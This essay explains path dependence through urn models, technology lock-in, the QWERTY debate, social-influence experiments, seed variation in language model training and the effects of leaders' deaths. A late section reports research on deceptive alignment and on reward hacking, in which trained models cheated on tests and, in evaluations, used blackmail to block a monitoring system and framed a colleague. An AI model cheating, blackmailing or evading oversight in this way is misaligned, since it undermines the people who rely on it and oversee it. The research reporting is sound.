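Suppose an urn is 70% red after 10,000 draws. It will almost certainly stay close to 70%, and an observer can measure the share more precisely by watching longer, but can't learn from this where a rerun would settle. Draws from a Pólya urn have exactly the same statistics as tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random between 0 and 1 before the first toss. So no single record, however long, can distinguish the urn from a coin that has a 70% chance of red in every run. A rerun of 10,000 tosses of that coin would finish between 69% and 71% red about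 97% of the time, while a rerun of the urn would do so only 2% of the time.

Early luck matters less when the urn starts with more balls. With 100 balls of each colour at the start, the standard deviation of the final share is about 0.035 instead of 0.29. The strength of the feedback matters too. If the chance of drawing a colour rises more steeply than its share, one colour eventually makes up almost the whole urn. For example, if the chance is proportional to the square of the number of balls, a colour with 60% of the balls has a 69% chance of gaining the next one.

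### How a market can lock in

Economists had long known of a similar problem in markets. Alfred Marshall saw in the nineteenth century that if several firms' costs keep falling as they grow, one of them ends up with the whole market, but he couldn't determine which. The answer that Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave was that it may depend on the order in which buyers happen to arrive. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, sets out the model:

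1. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each buys once and keeps the purchase.
2. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they arrive in random order.
3. Each technology becomes more valuable to everyone as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn to improve it. Economists call this increasing returns.
4. Each buyer chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment.

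Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. People who prefer A initially value it at 10 units and B at 8, while people who prefer B have the opposite values. Every earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. If A has 50 adopters and B has 29, then even someone who naturally prefers B gets 8 + 5 = 13 from A and only 10 + 2.9 = 12.9 from B. From that point everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. This is lock-in, a path-dependent result that has become very costly or impossible to reverse.

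Until then, each buyer who prefers A raises A's lead by one, and each buyer who prefers B lowers it by one. This process, called a random walk, ends when either technology is 21 buyers ahead, which takes 21 × 21 = 441 buyers on average. If A leads by x, its chance of taking the whole market is (21 + x)/42. A lead of seven therefore raises A's chance from a half to two thirds, even though seven buyers would be a trivial number in the later market.

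The same random arrivals have almost no effect if adoption doesn't change a technology's value. A's lead still wanders, but after 10,000 buyers it is typically about 100, which puts A's share within about half a percentage point of 50%. If popularity makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power uses up the best dam sites, buyers turn to whichever technology is behind and the market again splits evenly. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page's commentary on the 1989 paper, distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions. Every market in Arthur's model starts from the same state, with no adopters, and the markets diverge because buyers then arrive in different orders.

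The winner can be predictable even when a market locks in to one technology. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* restates the model as a gambling problem and gives the formula for the odds of winning when one preference is more common. With Puffert's numbers, technology A wins about 70% of the time if 51% of buyers naturally prefer it, and more than 98% of the time if 55% do. A modest advantage can outweigh luck when lock-in takes many steps.

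A lock-in can also be harmful without involving any chance. In another version, all buyers are alike. A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. Every buyer picks A. After 90 purchases A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it. Anyone who knew these figures could have predicted this from the start. Whether a result is predictable is a separate question from whether it is good, though participants in the most famous dispute about lock-in have often confused the two.

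### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

That dispute is about the arrangement of letters on English keyboards. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the inventor Christopher Sholes developed it by trial and error because the metal arms that carried the letters on his typewriter kept clashing. Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals were introducing designs that avoided the clashes. One alternative keyboard had the letters DHIATENSOR in its home row, enough to write more than 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly settling on QWERTY.

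David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was first taught on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices valued a typewriter more if they could hire people who knew its layout, so each trained typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to offices, and each new machine made QWERTY training more attractive to typists. Makers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists couldn't easily change their habits, so the makers adapted to the typists. David concluded that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". As evidence he cited U.S. Navy experiments of the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days.

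The claim that QWERTY is much worse than Dvorak's layout has not held up. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that it is worse at all. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that Lieutenant Commander Dvorak, who held a patent on the layout, wrote the Navy's 1944 study himself. In 1956 Earl Strong tested 20 typists for the U.S. government and found no case for switching. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6% at most, although the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

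Galbraith and Kay also deny that the QWERTY layout was an accident. On Sholes's machine, two letters were likely to jam if their arms hung side by side and a typist struck them in quick succession. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, such pairs come up 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that Sholes solved the jamming problem, but it doesn't explain why people kept QWERTY after his machine went out of use.

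To explain that, Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY also lets typists alternate hands often. On their scale, it scores 15 points and Dvorak scores 11, but they devised the scale themselves, and it uses only ten common pairs of letters and five common triples. They also point out that QWERTY still dominates even though computer users can now rearrange their keys in software. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because David thought that typists' habits held the layout in place, and typists who switch layouts in software still have to learn the new one. The move from typewriters to computers might have broken up the old pattern, like winter in Lorenz's model, but typists kept their habits.

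Liebowitz and Margolis make a more general objection in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), a version of their argument for general readers. They grant that the past influences the future but think this shows only that some things are durable. They doubt the stronger claim that markets stay stuck with a worse choice when people know of a better one and switching would be worth the cost, because someone could usually make money by correcting the mistake.

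We can test this on the example where everyone buys A. A company that owned B could pay the first twenty buyers to choose it, starting with 6 units and paying 0.3 less each time, for a total of 63 units. After that, B would be worth more than A without a subsidy. By the ninetieth purchase, it would be worth about 21 units more than A, so the company could recover the whole subsidy from a few late buyers. Experimental evidence also supports Liebowitz and Margolis. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets and found none.

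Puffert replies that the correction requires foresight. A company will subsidise B only if it knows that B will improve faster, and people choosing among new technologies seldom do. His best example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. George Stephenson used 4 feet 8.5 inches because he had worked on a mining tramway with that gauge, and more than half the world's railways now have it. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge than Stephenson's, but not by enough to justify the cost of converting. Early builders of local lines also did not foresee long-distance traffic, so neighbouring regions ended up with different gauges. North American railways soon agreed on one standard when that traffic grew, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. Spain did not convert, at an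 estimated cost of $5 billion.

Britain's small coal wagons are a harder case for Liebowitz and Margolis. Puffert cites the historian Scott, who estimated that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. Everyone could see the problem, but foresight alone did not bring about the change, because many separate owners held the wagons, rules protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the wagons had changed. Britain replaced the wagons only after it nationalised the railways and mines following the Second World War. Another historian defends the small wagons as efficient for small deliveries, and it isn't clear whether changing the ownership rules sooner would have been worth the trouble.

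For forecasting, whether a different early history would have produced a different keyboard matters more than whether QWERTY is inefficient. If two layouts are equally good, nobody can predict from their merits which will win. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument helps show that lock-in is least likely when one option is clearly much better and somebody can profit from promoting it. History has more influence when the options are close in quality, when nobody yet knows which is better, or when many people would have to switch together. Choices among AI methods can meet these conditions, since a method may succeed partly because it suits the chips already in use, which researchers call the hardware lottery.

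### Three regimes

A forecaster who wants to predict some feature of AI development, such as the largest company's share of the market, could be in any of three regimes:

| What the forecaster can know | Example | What repeated runs would show |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run statistics of a single run | Tosses of a fair coin | Long runs all settle near the same value |
| Only the distribution over many runs | A Pólya urn with known contents, or Arthur's market | Runs settle at different values, with the same spread in every large batch |
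| Not even that distribution | An urn whose contents or rule nobody knows, or whose rule keeps changing | The spread is unknown beforehand and may differ between batches |

Repeated runs are the clearest way to tell these apart. Across many sets of coin tosses, the standard deviation of the share of heads falls from 0.05 after 100 tosses to 0.005 after 10,000. Across Pólya urns, it stays at about 0.29 however long they run. Even two runs help. Two long series of coin tosses will almost always finish within two percentage points of each other, while only about 4% of pairs of urns will. To learn whether the distribution is stable, we would need to compare one large batch of runs with another, or know the rule well enough to calculate the spread.

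If there is only one run, the forecaster may not know how the urn started. An urn that ends up 58% red could have started with one ball of each colour or with a hundred of each, and the record of draws fits both about equally well. A rerun starting with one of each could end with almost any share of red, while a rerun starting with a hundred of each would probably end between 43% and 57% red. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities places them in this last category, because there are no repeated cases and no model that people trust.

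Even without a full rerun, we can test for path dependence by checking whether the effect of a temporary push fades. If someone adds 100 extra red balls to an urn that holds 100 of each colour, the expected share of red rises from 50% to 67% and stays there. Adding 100 extra heads to a record of 100 heads and 100 tails also raises the share of heads to 67%, but after another 10,000 tosses it will fall back to about 50.5%. In the AI industry, a chip shortage or a lucky product launch can give one company or method such a push. We would then need to compare it with similar companies or methods that did not get one, and see whether the gap between them closes.

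Slow recovery can easily look like path dependence. Galbraith and Kay cite three conditions for identifying path dependence. There must be a reason for the early state to persist, the early state must still matter after a very long time, and the system must have reached a self-sustaining equilibrium. AI companies and their products are too new to meet the second condition, so a gap that has lasted three years might still close within ten.

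## Experiments that run the same process many times

Nobody can rerun the history of AI, but researchers have rerun smaller processes many times under the same conditions, including a market for songs, the spread of political opinions and the training of language models. These experiments show whether chance differences fade, as in a long series of coin tosses, or last, as in a Pólya urn.

### Eight markets for the same songs

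*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported an experiment on a website called Music Lab. Over five months, 14,341 people took part, most of them users of a site for teenagers. They could listen to any of 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice with different visitors. Each time, the site randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided everyone else among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, who also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All songs started with no downloads, so the worlds were eight runs of the same market. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, where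 people couldn't be influenced by others' choices.

In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the ranked version, visitors to the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded song at the top. The ranking made the crowd much more influential. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the random-order version and almost a 50% chance in the ranked one.

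The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds in the random-order version, and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the ranked version. The independent group in the ranked version had a coefficient of 0.19. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. In both versions, this was larger than the difference between random halves of the independent group. It was about 50% larger in the ranked version than in the random-order one, though a gap of that size had roughly a 6% chance of arising by luck.

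A song's quality limited the effect of chance on its success. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the best songs varied most between runs, so it was easier to predict that a bad song would fail than to predict how big a hit a good song would be.

The amount of inequality in these markets was climate-like, and the way the site displayed the songs acted as a forcing. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds of the ranked version than in any world of the random-order version. Someone who knew only how the songs were displayed could have predicted roughly how unequal the downloads would be, but not which good song would come first in a given world.

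Salganik and Watts then repeated the ranked version with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Inequality was about the same as before, but the order of the songs changed. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. The correlation between the songs' average ranks with the two audiences was 0.52, compared with 0.93 between the earlier random-order and ranked versions, whose audiences were similar. Some of what looks like luck in a single market may therefore come from who is in the audience, which a forecaster could in principle find out.

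### Whether early luck lasted

The worlds still differed when the experiments ended, but this doesn't tell us whether they would have stayed different. To find out which way they were heading, van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the songs' quality. These are the average correlations across the eight worlds:

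| Downloads | Random order | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier half | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Later half | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Independent choices, for comparison with the later half | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Later visitors to the random-order worlds chose good songs about as reliably as people who couldn't see what others had chosen. Choices improved less in the ranked worlds, and in one of those worlds they came to match song quality slightly less well. Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors could try only a few of the 48 songs and often missed the best, while later visitors used the download counts to find them.

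Salganik and colleagues concluded that more visitors would probably not have changed their results much, because their measure of unpredictability had levelled off. But that measure counts every download since the start, so it changes slowly when new visitors begin to choose differently.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking in a song market partway through an experiment with 12,207 participants. The most downloaded song then appeared with the download count of the least downloaded one, and so on down the list. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs recovered.

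Van de Rijt drew a different conclusion from the same data. Whenever a worse song had swapped download counts with a better one, the worse song's advantage shrank over time. Among later visitors in one world, the song ranked first before the swap got 99 downloads and the song ranked last got 58. In the other world, they got 75 and 74. In most pairs, visitors after the swap downloaded the better song more often despite the false counts. In the rest, the worse song still had more downloads in total, but the latest visitors already preferred the better one, so the totals alone made a slow recovery look like lock-in.

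A worse option can keep its lead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its current share. Suppose that only 15% of people naturally prefer option A, but by luck 95% of the first group choose it. If the chance of choosing A in each later group is halfway between 15% and A's share so far, 55% of the second group will choose it. If the groups are the same size, A's overall share then falls to 75%, so 45% of the third group choose it. In the long run, its share returns to 15%. In a Pólya urn, the chance always equals the current share, so the share has no tendency to return to a fixed value.

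Van de Rijt tested whether making the less appealing of two options look popular at the start could make it win. Up to 3,500 people per run chose between two pictures, pieces of music, texts or similar items, and the more appealing one still won every time. But he deliberately left out cases where popularity makes an option more useful. Arthur's model of competing technologies depends on that effect, which can easily produce lock-in.

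### Party opinion in parallel worlds

Political opinions may be harder to correct. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. They chose 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies, on which the parties had no strong existing positions. They randomly assigned people to ten worlds. In eight of them, each statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that world had so far been more likely to agree with it, and in red if Republicans had. People in the other two worlds didn't see which party was more likely to agree.

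In the simpler experiment, a survey, the colours more than doubled the average gap between the parties. But for 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more likely to agree in some worlds and Republicans in others. Democrats supported a statement about students' character in one world, for example, while Republicans supported it in four others. Between two of the eight worlds picked at random, the party more likely to agree with a given statement differed 49% of the time, about as often as chance would produce.

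These differences were too large to be sampling noise. The gap between the parties on an issue differed by an average of 28 percentage points between worlds, while random variation alone would typically produce a difference of seven or eight points in groups of this size. The positions of the first ten people in a world predicted those of everyone after them quite well, with a correlation of 0.67. Opinions in the worlds without colours predicted these later positions less well, with a correlation of 0.18 (the paper gives 0.43 elsewhere).

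In the other experiment, participants could win $100 by predicting which party would agree with each statement, and they had to pick an explanation first. Macy and colleagues expected the prize to strengthen the crowd's influence, but the prize weakened it. People seem to have thought harder about what each statement meant, and 38% of their predictions went against the trend they had just seen. The first ten people's answers now correlated less strongly with later opinion (0.42) than the results from the worlds without colours did (0.69). How much early luck matters can therefore depend on what people are thinking about when they choose.

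Unlike the Music Lab worlds, the political worlds showed no sign of converging between the first and last thirds of participants. Macy and colleagues attribute this to what participants could see. Music Lab visitors saw each song's count, which shrank relative to the others when people chose differently. The colour of a political statement stayed the same whether a party was ahead by one point or by fifty, so an early lead kept its full influence until it disappeared.

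*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a condition for lock-in. Suppose that 45% of people choose A and 55% choose B when the two are equally popular, a difference in appeal of ten points. Suppose also that people favour whichever option is ahead, however small its lead, and that moving from just behind to just ahead raises A's chance of being chosen by 20 points, from 35% to 55%. Once A gets ahead by luck, more than half of the people who follow choose it, and it can stay ahead indefinitely. If the jump were only six points, from 42% to 48%, A's lead would shrink. Lock-in on the less appealing option is therefore always possible if the jump is larger than the difference in appeal.

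Gelastopoulos and colleagues analysed data from three sets of experiments, including the political one, and found lock-in wherever the jump was large enough and rarely elsewhere. A small jump doesn't rule out lock-in, because other kinds of influence can also cause it. The finding supports the view that early luck lasts longest when the options are close in appeal. It also explains why Music Lab and the political experiments could give such different results.

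### Language models that differ only in their seed

Researchers can rerun the training of an AI model more easily than they can rerun a market, because a computer can repeat every step. A language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, start at random values, and training adjusts them so that the model predicts text better. A number called the random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting values and the order of the text. If researchers change only the seed, they get an ensemble of models that differ only by chance.

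van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 such runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They carried out 45 of the runs themselves and took the other five from an earlier project called Pythia. All the models learned from the same collection of about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size nearly always got similar scores on multiple-choice tests. Only two of the 50 models were outliers, and in both, the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, had suddenly shot up during training. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, so the risk isn't negligible, but a developer who noticed such a spike could resume training from an earlier saved copy.

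The individual answers varied much more than the scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. By the end of training it was about 0.5. On a four-option test, where two models would match by luck a quarter of the time, that means they give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Two models can therefore get the same score while getting different questions right. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small did no better than chance on several of the harder tests.

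Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten seeds at each size through training. They compared the probabilities that the models gave to each possible next token, using a measure that is zero when two models make identical predictions and rises as the predictions differ. Training took 143,000 steps, and the models went through four phases:

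1. For about the first 16 steps, all the models treated every token as almost equally likely, and the differences between them hardly changed.
2. Up to about step 256, they learned how common each token is and quickly became more alike.
3. Up to about step 2,000, they began to use the surrounding text, each in a different way, and quickly grew apart.
4. After that they slowly became more alike again, and the larger models did so faster.

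All the models kept improving at predicting text during the third phase, even as they became less alike. The smallest models never properly converged again, and ended training about as different from one another as they had started. The larger models agreed on common words and on function words such as "the", but differed more on nouns and verbs. On rare words, they were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning.

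In Lorenz's weather models, two runs that have separated don't come back together and stay together. Training runs of larger language models partly do, presumably because training keeps correcting every run towards the same patterns in the text.

### Abilities that some runs never learn

Pretraining loss usually falls smoothly as models get larger, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a particular size. Researchers have argued about whether these jumps are real or come from scoring answers only as right or wrong. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that many of the jumps come from chance differences between training runs.

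In one experiment, researchers trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. A researcher who trained only one model per size would often have seen a similar jump, though with some seeds the improvement would have looked smooth.

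The average over many runs can be predictable even when no single run scores close to it. If 30% of runs reach 90% accuracy and the rest get nothing right, the average is 27%, but a developer who can afford only one run will get either 90% or 0%.

The model's design limited how much luck mattered. Zhao and colleagues found that no single-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, and most runs succeeded at the largest sizes. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the split didn't come only from the scoring method.

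Training a larger language model from scratch hundreds of times would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and reset their final layers to random values. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI systems. They trained 80 copies of each model on each mixture, each copy with a different random reset. When exam questions made up 5% of the training text, nearly all 80 copies of the smaller model, which has 500 million parameters, scored close to zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did about as well as random guessing or better. A model three times the size consistently reached that level at 10%.

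The copies that scored near zero did so because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. The experiment therefore shows that chance can affect whether a model learns to answer in a test's format, but it provides much less evidence about whether chance affects what the model knows. The copies also shared nearly all of their earlier training, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have differed if each had been trained from scratch.

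Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the Pythia models for the cause of this luck. They gave the models short tasks, such as continuing a repeated string of digits, and found when in training each run first got the answer right. The timing varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the string, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also tended to learn it earlier.

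The ability usually appeared abruptly, at the same time as a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Before the change, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly, and afterwards they concentrated it on the digits that mattered. To test whether this change caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns from 16 heads into the last version of the model saved before the change. This recovered most of the ability without further training.

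In this experiment, chance affected when the larger models learned the task but not whether they had learned it by the end. We can't tell whether the small models that failed would have learned it with more training.

### High and low path dependence in training

Differences between runs matter for safety because two models can do equally well in training and then behave differently in new situations. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gives the example of a model trained to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both work perfectly in training, but when the colours are swapped, models consistently sort by colour.

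Hubinger distinguishes between high and low path dependence in training. When path dependence is high, runs of the same training process can produce very different models, depending on what each happens to learn first. When it is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same solution whatever happens early on, as with the coloured objects.

Hubinger gives evidence both for and against path dependence, the idea that the result of training depends on the route it takes. Copies of BERT, an early language model, sometimes behaved very differently on new kinds of examples even though they were trained on the same data. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards, often succeeds in one run and fails in another with the same setup. The evidence against path dependence includes grokking, in which a model seems to learn little of use about an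 arithmetic task for a long time and then arrives at the exact method. Researchers have also found that training produces a particular solution about as often as picking random models and keeping those that do well, so the route seems to matter little. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both pictures plausible, with many possibilities in between.

The degree of path dependence in training affects how much developers' methods matter. If path dependence is low, small differences between companies' training methods are unlikely to make one company's models safe and another's dangerous, because the methods would lead to much the same solution. If it is high, a company might have to copy another's safe training process very closely to get a safe model, and might still get an unsafe one by chance. But tests partway through training would be more informative, since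 what a model learns early would be more likely to last.

Low path dependence would make outcomes more uniform, but not necessarily safer. Suppose five companies use similar methods, and we give each a 20% chance of producing a model with dangerous goals. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one company produces such a model is about 67%. If all five must get the same result, the chance falls to 20%, but if one model is dangerous, all five are.

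Repeating training with different random seeds tests only part of how sensitive the outcome is to small changes. A different seed is like a slightly different starting state in a chaotic system, while a different training method is like a slightly different equation. Runs with different seeds could all give similar results, and a small change to the method could still shift the results of every run.

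*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found something close to this pattern in an experiment on misaligned behaviour. Jose and Stastny gave Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 coding problems with faulty tests and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for passing the tests. Earlier research had found that models that learn this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, can also begin to behave badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny scored this wider misbehaviour by averaging ten measures, including whether the model used blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and whether it framed a colleague for breaking the rules.

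Five runs of the same training gave misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. In other runs, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that the model would then not connect cheating with being bad in general. The documents instead raised the scores, which were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. If the documents had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 126 chance that the runs with documents would get the four highest of the nine scores.

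The highest score in each group was nearly one and a half times the lowest, so a company that tested only one run could have misjudged how severe the problem was. But the change of method mattered more than luck, since every run without the documents scored lower than every run with them. An even smaller change, telling the model during training that cheating counted as good behaviour in this case, also greatly reduced wider misbehaviour. The model still cheated, but it misbehaved in other ways about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions in other models.

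This is evidence against assuming that small differences between companies' methods won't matter for safety. But it is only one experiment, with four or five runs per method. All the runs also started from the same finished model and trained for only about 24 steps, so we don't know how much the results would vary if the researchers had also repeated the original training.

### From small experiments to frontier models and companies

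Llama 3.3 is about 170 times the size of the largest PolyPythias model, and nobody has published a comparable set of 50 runs for the most capable models. The results from small models give some reason to expect the seed to matter less as models grow. Among the models tested, runs of the larger ones with different seeds became similar again faster, and the larger models learned the same tasks earlier and more reliably.

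But Zhao and colleagues found the greatest differences between runs at sizes where models could only just learn a task. A larger model learns the same task more reliably, but it can also only just learn some harder tasks, and chance may matter again for those. If this pattern holds for the most capable models, their newest abilities, which developers and governments most want to know about in advance, will be the hardest to predict from one run, even while average scores follow a smooth trend.

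Another reason for caution is that the PolyPythias runs didn't include reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily. In pretraining, every run learns from the same text whatever the model does, which helps runs that have diverged become similar again. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so a run that happens to discover a trick early will use it more often and get more rewards for it, much as drawing a colour from a Pólya urn makes that colour more likely next time.

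Music Lab is even less direct evidence about the AI industry. Its songs were free, never changed and did not become more useful as more people downloaded them. An AI company can improve its product, cut its prices or copy a rival, all of which could help it recover from bad luck. It can also use the revenue from an early success to buy more computing power, which could make its good luck last. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, where advertising and media attention add to it, so their experiment may understate the role of chance in those markets.

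A company's early lead in AI could fade, like the false popularity of most bad songs, or persist, like the party colours. The outcome will depend partly on whether customers and investors respond to the size of the lead or only to who is ahead, and on whether being ahead improves the product. The music and opinion experiments left out the effect of being ahead on the product, and rerunning a model's training can't measure either effect.

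## Evidence from history on leaders, inventions and close calls

Historical accidents can sometimes be studied almost like experiments, because researchers can compare what happened after them with what happened where there was no such accident. For example, a heart attack removes one leader from power, a bullet narrowly misses another, or a war cuts scientists off from colleagues working on the same problems.

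### Leaders who die in office

Countries often change leaders because the economy is doing badly, so a recovery under the new leader is weak evidence that the leader caused it. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Economic growth didn't predict when these deaths happened. They found 57 usable cases in records of 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000.

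For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth fluctuates under any leader, so they compared these changes with changes in the same countries at other times. The variance of the changes was 31% higher around a leader's death than normal. As a check, they moved all the dates of death back by five or six years and found nothing unusual.

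We can work out the size of the effect from this. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The difference between two five-year averages would therefore have a standard deviation of 6 × √(2/5), or about 3.8 points, even if leaders made no difference. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, half of the extra 31% comes from the leader who died and half from the successor, so each contributes

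√(0.31 × 3.8² ÷ 2) ≈ 1.5 points.

A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would make an economy about 16% larger after ten years than under an average leader.

The effect was stronger in autocracies, at 2.1 points, and strongest under autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Inflation also tended to change after an autocrat died. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. That may be because democratic institutions limit what a leader can do. But the test can only detect differences between one leader and the next, so it would also find no effect if democracies tended to replace leaders with similar people.

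Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was almost zero. The leader's age and time in office didn't predict which way growth would change. So a forecaster who learns that an autocrat is dying can expect an unusually large change in growth but can't tell whether growth will rise or fall.

It is hard to tell what a particular leader contributed, even in hindsight. China's income per person grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death in 1976, and Mao may well have caused a difference that large. But a leader's typical effect on growth, 1.5 percentage points, is much smaller than the ordinary fluctuation of 3.8 points. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) tried to estimate each national leader's contribution separately and found few that were statistically significant.

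Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared what happened after successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders. Once an assassin has fired or a bomb has gone off, luck largely determines whether the leader dies. Of the 298 attempts they collected from 1875 to 2004, 59 succeeded. Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an assassination than in the year after a failed attempt, and these moves tended to last. Some of the gap could come from autocrats who survived and then tightened their control, but in that case too, luck affected how a country was governed for years.

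### Whether a founder resembles an autocrat

At some AI companies, the founders hold most of the votes, so nobody can dismiss them. Formally, such a company looks like an autocracy without a legislature, while a company whose board can replace the chief executive looks more like a democracy. Jones and Olken studied only countries, but they mention earlier research, which found that individual chief executives affect how their firms behave.

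Founders differ from autocrats in that a founder's engineers, customers and investors can go to a competitor, while most people who live under an autocrat can't easily leave. This limits how badly a founder can run a company before it shrinks. Competition also limits how much a founder's decisions affect everyone else, since a rival may build whatever the company fails to build. A founder could therefore affect one company's products and safety practices as much as an autocrat affects a country, but have much less effect on whether the industry develops a technology at all. How much less depends on how easily someone else would have done the same work, and the history of invention provides some evidence about this.

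### Inventions made more than once

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that discoveries rarely depend on one person. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), he hypothesized that every discovery could in principle have had several discoverers, and that those with only one are the exceptions that need explaining. Merton had collected about 260 examples of multiple discovery. He also noticed that scholars had repeatedly and independently discovered the pattern itself since at least the early nineteenth century.

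Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on near-simultaneous inventions like the following in arguing that the future of AI is already fixed. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the US patent office for almost identical telephones. The office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

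These cases suggest that the telephone would have arrived at about the same time without Bell. But its ownership depended on chance events and had lasting effects. Bell got the patent, and the company that grew out of it dominated American telephony for most of the next century.

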